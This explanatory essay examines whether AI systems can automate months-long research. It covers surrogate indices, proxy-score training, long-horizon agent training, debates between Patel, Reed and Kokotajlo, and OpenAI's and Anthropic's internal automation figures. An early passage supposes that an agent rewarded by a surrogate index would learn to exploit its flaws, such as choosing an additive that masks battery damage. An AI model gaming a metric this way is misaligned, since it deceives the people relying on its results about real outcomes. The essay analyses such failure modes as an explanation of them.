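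*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this method. Unconfoundedness means that, among cases with the same background information, nothing hidden affects both the decision and the results. Comparability means the early measurements predict the outcome in the same way in old and new projects. Surrogacy means the decision affects the late outcome only through the early measurements, so once those measurements and the background are known, knowing the decision should not improve the prediction.

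An additive that releases spare charge during the first ten cycles would break the surrogacy assumption, because it would hide damage from the early measurement without preventing it. A cell with the additive might lose only 0.2% after five cycles, so the index would predict a loss of 2% after 50. But the coating would still be cracking, and once the spare charge ran out, the cell could lose 20% like the others. An agent rewarded by the index would learn to use the additive. A microscope image of the coating after five cycles might reveal the problem.

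*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the assumption is easier to defend with more early measurements, but that hidden causes can still break it. For example, careful technicians might build cells with both low early losses and long lives. The early loss would then predict the lifetime, but reducing it some other way might not make a cell last longer. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a decision improves the early measurement but makes the late outcome worse.

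The method has worked in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's predictions with actual revenue after 18 months. After the first month, their estimates of a treatment's effect were indistinguishable. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo, so it mattered that the index had learned how early results relate to later ones. But an agent would tend to exploit flaws in the index, as evolutionary searches exploit flaws in their scores. A laboratory could guard against this by running some of the chosen cells for the full 50 cycles and updating the index with their results.

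Samanta and colleagues tested simpler proxies in four computational fields. Their agents could see an easily computed score during the research, and the finished work then went through a separate final evaluation. The researchers trained some agents on improvements in the easily computed score and others only on whether the final work succeeded.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on final success | Trained on cheap scores |
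|---|---|---|---|
| Finding formulas (solved out of 100) | 50 | 65 | 60 |
| Finding physical laws (solved out of 100) | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Improving neural networks (wins over untrained agent in 100 pairs) | – | 49 | 58 |
| Finding causal networks (solved out of 100) | 76 | 56 | 48 |

Training on easily computed proxy scores did better than training on final success in two fields and worse in the other two. On causal networks, both kinds of training lowered the result from 76, to 48 with the proxy scores and 56 with final success, so a misleading proxy may not explain the whole drop. An agent trained on the same proxy scores with another version of the training method solved 84. How the agent learned from its scores therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the scores themselves. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

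### From half an hour to several months

If skills from short tasks carried over to long ones, developers could train agents mostly on short tasks, which provide many outcomes. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) found little such transfer in a model with 1.7 billion weights. After training, the model completed every four-step task, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and none with 16 steps. Compounding errors don't fully explain these failures, because the model had learned to handle the beginning of a task but not the situations that arise later. Even when the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps, it chose the right action only 69% of the time in the second half of the eight-step tasks, and about half the time after the fourth step of the 16-step tasks.

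Training on long runs can also teach bad habits. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), models trained on the shortest examples stopped too early, and those trained on the longest kept working on problems they had already solved. One model in the second group produced a working program, then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting issue.

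Developers can also lengthen training tasks gradually. *R-Horizon* (2025) links short problems so that later ones depend on earlier ones, creating long tasks whose answers a program can check. *KLong* (2026) splits records of very long tasks into pieces for initial training, then uses reinforcement learning with increasing time limits. Its agent clearly beat strong competitors on such tasks. Linked problems with fixed answers train an agent to keep track of earlier results but give it no practice in deciding when to abandon a hypothesis.

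Faraday provides the most direct evidence on whether training on short research tasks helps with longer ones. It trained on tasks limited to 30 minutes and later an hour, then attempted eight full-scale replications with up to eight hours and eight GPUs. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on average and beat it on five of the eight tasks. If the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still win five or more tasks 36% of the time. Falck and colleagues ran each agent only once per task and had not checked the judge against experts on work of this size. They also didn't test the model Faraday was trained from on the long tasks, so it is unclear how much the short training helped. The replications were also far shorter than research that takes months, since eight weeks of continuous work is 168 times as long as eight hours.

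#### Would a human-like learner need this training?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that AI companies' heavy investment in training on verifiable outcomes suggests that they are not close to building a human-like learner. He reasons that if models will soon learn on the job, there is little point in teaching them to use a browser or a spreadsheet beforehand, and if they won't, AGI is not near. He also finds it very implausible that a researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to build a system that has it.

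One of Patel's examples comes from a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard problem and easy to train for. Patel objects that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, so custom training for each one would not be worthwhile.

Transfer between fields weakens the case for Patel's choice between learning on the job and needless preparation. If practice on 242 machine learning tasks makes an agent better at replicating results in materials science, the training is useful even though the agent's weights stay fixed afterwards. Samanta and colleagues also found transfer. They trained an agent's decisions only in the other three fields, and it solved 84 of the causal network tasks, compared with 76 without training. However, its forecasts had also been trained on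 causal networks.

Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common skills once and share them among all copies of a model. But he objects that most jobs also require skills specific to one workplace, and the studies of transfer hardly address this. Faraday learned a general approach to replication, but nobody tested whether it gets better at working in a particular laboratory after a month there.

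The evidence therefore supports training on short tasks as a way to build better research agents, but not yet as a way to build a human-like learner, which would require training that improves the agent's ability to learn. One could test for this improvement by giving Faraday and its original model the same series of related projects, letting both keep notes, and comparing how much each improves from the first project to the last.

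## Must a system that can do months of research be generally capable?

People disagree about whether an AI system that doesn't learn as people do could ever take over research completely. The argument that it couldn't has two premises:

1. Necessity: research that lasts for months requires long-horizon coherence, continual learning and sample efficiency close to those of a good human researcher.
2. Generality: whatever gives an AI system these abilities will also let it do almost any other job.

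If both are true, AI can't automate science before it becomes generally capable. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests the complete automation of 95% of knowledge work jobs as a standard for general capability. This standard leaves out manual work.

The conclusion needs both premises. If necessity is false, a system might do research without the three abilities. Evolutionary search, for example, finds mathematical constructions using a model with fixed weights and hardly any memory. If generality is false, a system might have the three abilities only in research. For example, an agent might learn from every experiment because it can test each lesson within minutes by running a program. It could get better at AI research for years but still learn little as a sales manager, because customers may take a year to leave and may never explain why.

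### Why the argument is persuasive

Long research projects plausibly require continual learning because a model's training data can't include findings that nobody has made yet. A project may start from published work, but after a year its most important results could be its own, and whoever runs it has to absorb them to choose the next step. This ability to learn is plausibly general because human learning is. The battery chemist could have become a lawyer or an editor with the same brain. Patel likewise thinks a human-like learner would largely solve robotics.

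In a December 2025 essay, Patel uses these ideas to argue against a popular plan. Some people who expect rapid progress told him that AI companies only need enough reinforcement learning to build a superhuman AI researcher. A million copies of this "automated Ilya", named after Ilya Sutskever, would then work out how machines can learn efficiently from experience. Patel compares the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. He doubts that a system without a child's learning ability would solve the problem, especially since people have been working on it for most of a century.

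Patel's argument from AI companies' spending also applies to this plan, because a company doesn't need to teach a model to make PowerPoint slides in order to automate Sutskever's research. But a company that expected to have an automated researcher within two years would still want revenue in the meantime, so it would still have reason to teach its models to make slides for the paying customers who want them.

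The comparison with children is also weaker than it looks, because an inventor doesn't need to have the ability it invents. Evolution's blind variation and selection produced children's ability to learn, though this took an enormous number of trials. An automated researcher that learns badly might likewise find a better learning method through many attempts, if it can tell quickly and reliably which of two methods works better.

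Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that such a system could be generally capable. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that most of the practice AI would need isn't recorded anywhere. For example, the internet is full of strategy advice for the board game Dominion, and Claude writes compellingly about the game but isn't great at playing it. A model that learns from advice learns to produce advice that looks good. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because the data the model would need doesn't exist.

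Reed also thinks simulation would not supply what is missing, because no one knows how customers or voters will react to something new until they react. Tests inside a data centre can also mislead. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept on the programming benchmark SWE-bench. He therefore thinks AI researchers cut off from the world could not judge the merits of two continual learning algorithms, since they would lack a varied set of real problems to test them on.

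Reed admits his essay makes "bombastic claims" and his statement about missing data is partly a guess. His isolated data centre is also an extreme case, because AI companies already have customers in many occupations and can learn from some of their work. But his point applies to the chemist. Thinking or simulation could not have replaced observing the ring of cracks on her coating unless someone had already measured how that coating behaves under a clamp.

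However, Reed's argument supports only half of the case. If AI gets good only at what it can practise, a system that has practised AI research will be good at that and little else, so it would not have to be generally capable. Reed argues that general superintelligence would not quickly follow after companies automate AI research. Patel and Reed both predict a slow route to general capability, but only Patel's argument implies that automated AI research has to wait for it.

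### Research with quick checks and good records

General capability seems least necessary for research whose results a program can check and whose background is mostly written down. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says he thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, make some part of it larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, are rare. He believes AI can't yet invent such ideas but may be able to automate its own development without them, though more slowly. In May 2026, he estimated an over 60% chance that AI research and development would be done with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

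Some of the evidence for the Lego view is strong. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another experiment, agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best possible result in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. Anthropic acknowledges that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Both sets of results come from Anthropic, which sells the models.

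Clark's other examples are less impressive. In a test of how well AI systems could fine-tune small models for benchmarks, the best systems scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by people. When mathematicians tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, it produced 13 solutions, and they considered one of them mildly interesting. Clark acknowledges that mathematics and computer science may be unusually well suited to AI. If so, success there is weak evidence of how AI would do in fields like battery chemistry.

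OpenAI is also planning a system built around research. According to a summary of Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that work coherently and indefinitely. Such a lab would need long-horizon coherence, but it would not have to match people in every way. For example, it would not have to learn one podcast audience's taste or recognise a macrophage on one hospital's slides. It might also manage with poor sample efficiency, because its experiments would run on computers.

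A system could automate much of AI research without being generally capable. Automating science as a whole would be much harder, because science also needs physical experiments. A system could read every paper on brittle coatings, but someone would still have to build the cells and wait for them to degrade.

### People who supply the direction and the memory

Not every member of a research team needs every ability. People could choose the questions, remember what they learned from earlier projects and notice when a line of work has stalled, while agents do the rest. Anthropic argues that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good research taste, because each researcher could direct far more work.

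Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of her time choosing directions and the rest carrying them out. If agents took over all the work of carrying them out, she could direct ten times as many projects. This would help the battery chemist less than an AI researcher. With ten times as much testing equipment, the chemist could run ten projects at once, but each would still take about four months, and she could not start the clamping experiment before seeing the cracks.

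A project that depends on a person's memory and judgment is not fully automated, so this arrangement does not refute the original argument. But it makes the argument less important, since science could become much faster and less expensive long before AI is generally capable. The arrangement could also hide what agents still lack. If the chemist reminds her agents to check the holders, an observer might think the agents had learned to do so, when only she had.

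Pachocki wants people to stay involved in AI research even if they are no longer needed. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) quotes him as writing that the core challenge of automating AI research is doing it "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". He seems less worried about whether the research can be automated at all.

### Automating coding first and learning later

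Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, thinks automated AI research will come before continual learning, the reverse of the order in the original argument. In reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, he said they mostly agreed except about continual learning. Patel saw a 50% chance of AI that learns on the job like a person by 2032, and Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected AI to become superhuman at coding around early 2028, which would speed up the search for better algorithms and lead to full automation of AI research, speeding it up again. Continual learning, which might otherwise have arrived in 2032, would then arrive later in 2028.

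In AI 2027, the transition to continual learning is gradual. Developers fine-tune their models on new experience every week, then every day, until automated research produces a more elegant method. This fine-tuning resembles the periodic retraining that companies could already do, so the scenario doesn't require a sudden jump from poor learning to human-like learning.

A comment below Patel's December essay estimates how much AI could speed up work on continual learning. It assumes that continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace. If models can do nearly all the coding and help analyse experiments in a few years, the 5 to 15 years of work left by then might take only 1 to 3. That requires research to go five times as fast as it does now.

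The same commenter suggests that a large group of agents could learn quickly even if each one learns slowly. The group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill, but with tens of thousands of copies it could still collect that data sooner. It could also notice which skills its members lack and build tasks to teach those skills. The commenter makes an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 wars. Battery research would be a milder exception, since a thousand copies of the chemist's project would need 12,000 cells, which is expensive but not impossible.

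How much coding can speed up research on continual learning depends on how long the experiments take. Researchers can already measure some kinds of learning in hours, for example with Continual Learning Bench's series of related tasks. But if Reed is right, they can only find out which method is better by using the methods in real workplaces. Suppose each test took three months and a good method required ten improvements, each building on the last. The tests alone would take two and a half years, however fast the agents wrote the code.

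Patel expects slower, more continuous progress. He thinks companies will release systems that they call continual learning and that are real progress, but that human-level learning could take another 5 to 10 years. Even if Kokotajlo is right and the original argument is wrong about the order, automated AI research might come only months before general capability.

### What OpenAI reports about its own research

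Research should be easiest to automate at AI companies, and their records can show how far automation has gone there. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, and OpenAI itself judged that the system met the definition. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

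OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August, counting eight hours of running time as one workday. This figure measures how long agents run, although Kahn described it as more than three days of research output per human day. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery in the same time.

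On 18 November, OpenAI published the newest figures on how often agents succeed on their own. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may explain only part of the increase.

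An agent with a 35% success rate would rarely finish a longer project alone. If a week's work consisted of five such tasks in a row, and success on each was independent of the others, the agent would complete all five without help about 0.5% of the time. A researcher would have to step in after a failure about three times that week. The arrangement may still be worthwhile for the researcher, but it falls far short of months of independent work.

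OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, which includes two figures from the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), shows how uneven the agents' abilities are:

| Type of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
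| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents did worst at writing code for running models, even though a program can test and time that code, so this pattern only partly fits the idea that agents succeed wherever results are easy to check. Those tasks may be larger, or may depend on undocumented details of OpenAI's systems. Being able to check the result helps an agent only if it can produce a good attempt.

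People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the central ideas behind its latest models, and Infobae summarises their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, they described developing some ideas in conversation with the programming agent Codex. One said Codex had found key insights, and another said their own idea only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Post-training and safety monitoring researchers still credited people with all the ideas they named.

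These answers depend on memory, and researchers may give themselves too much credit or forget where a suggestion came from. Some researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that needs careful review. But one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in generating ideas for long. In a separate poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. The poll was about help with the work, so it is weak evidence about who could run a project.

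### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the work AI does, rather than how often it succeeds. The index is based on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

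Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5. Anthropic calculated these shares from Slack messages and other internal documents. It acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

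Even a perfectly accurate index would not show how close Anthropic is to full automation. If Claude led 90% of the work and people had to do the other 10%, that 10% could determine how fast the whole project moved. It might also be the work that requires continual learning. An index that gave extra weight to tasks that hold up a project would be more informative but much harder to calculate.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually extensive access to the company. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it showed overall,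 so more openness would help outsiders but might not resolve the uncertainty.

### Has research become faster?

If agents were taking over research, progress should speed up. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. A month earlier, Amodei had estimated that coding models gave a total speed-up of only 15 to 20%. The two numbers may measure different things, because a person can produce four times as much code and analysis while a project still waits for computing power or a decision.

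According to the same Russian-language report, OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, about what one would expect if agents had cut the time research takes by a seventh and changed nothing else. The real difference could be smaller, since the two versions of the index may not be comparable. It could also grow, because recent models partly reflect research done before agents became so widely used.

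None of these figures is close to the fivefold acceleration in the comment on Patel's essay. But Kokotajlo expects such a large acceleration only after AI has automated coding, and agents that complete a quarter of OpenAI's tasks on code for running models have not automated it. The figures therefore give his forecast little support so far, but they don't refute it.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mainly capability benchmarks, may not reflect real-world automation. Among other measures, they propose tracking the share of AI research spending that goes to capital instead of people. Spending of this kind is rising quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. High spending on agents shows that researchers find them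 useful, but not that agents could do the research alone.

So far, the records fit the original argument and the alternatives equally well. Neither company reports a part of its research that AI does entirely alone, and Clark, Kokotajlo and Pachocki also expected people to be directing the work in 2026. When OpenAI's researchers explain what they still do better than agents, they mostly mention knowing which ideas are worth pursuing and judging the quality of code, data and writing. A model could perhaps learn such judgment from past projects before release, which is one reason to doubt that it must learn on the job.
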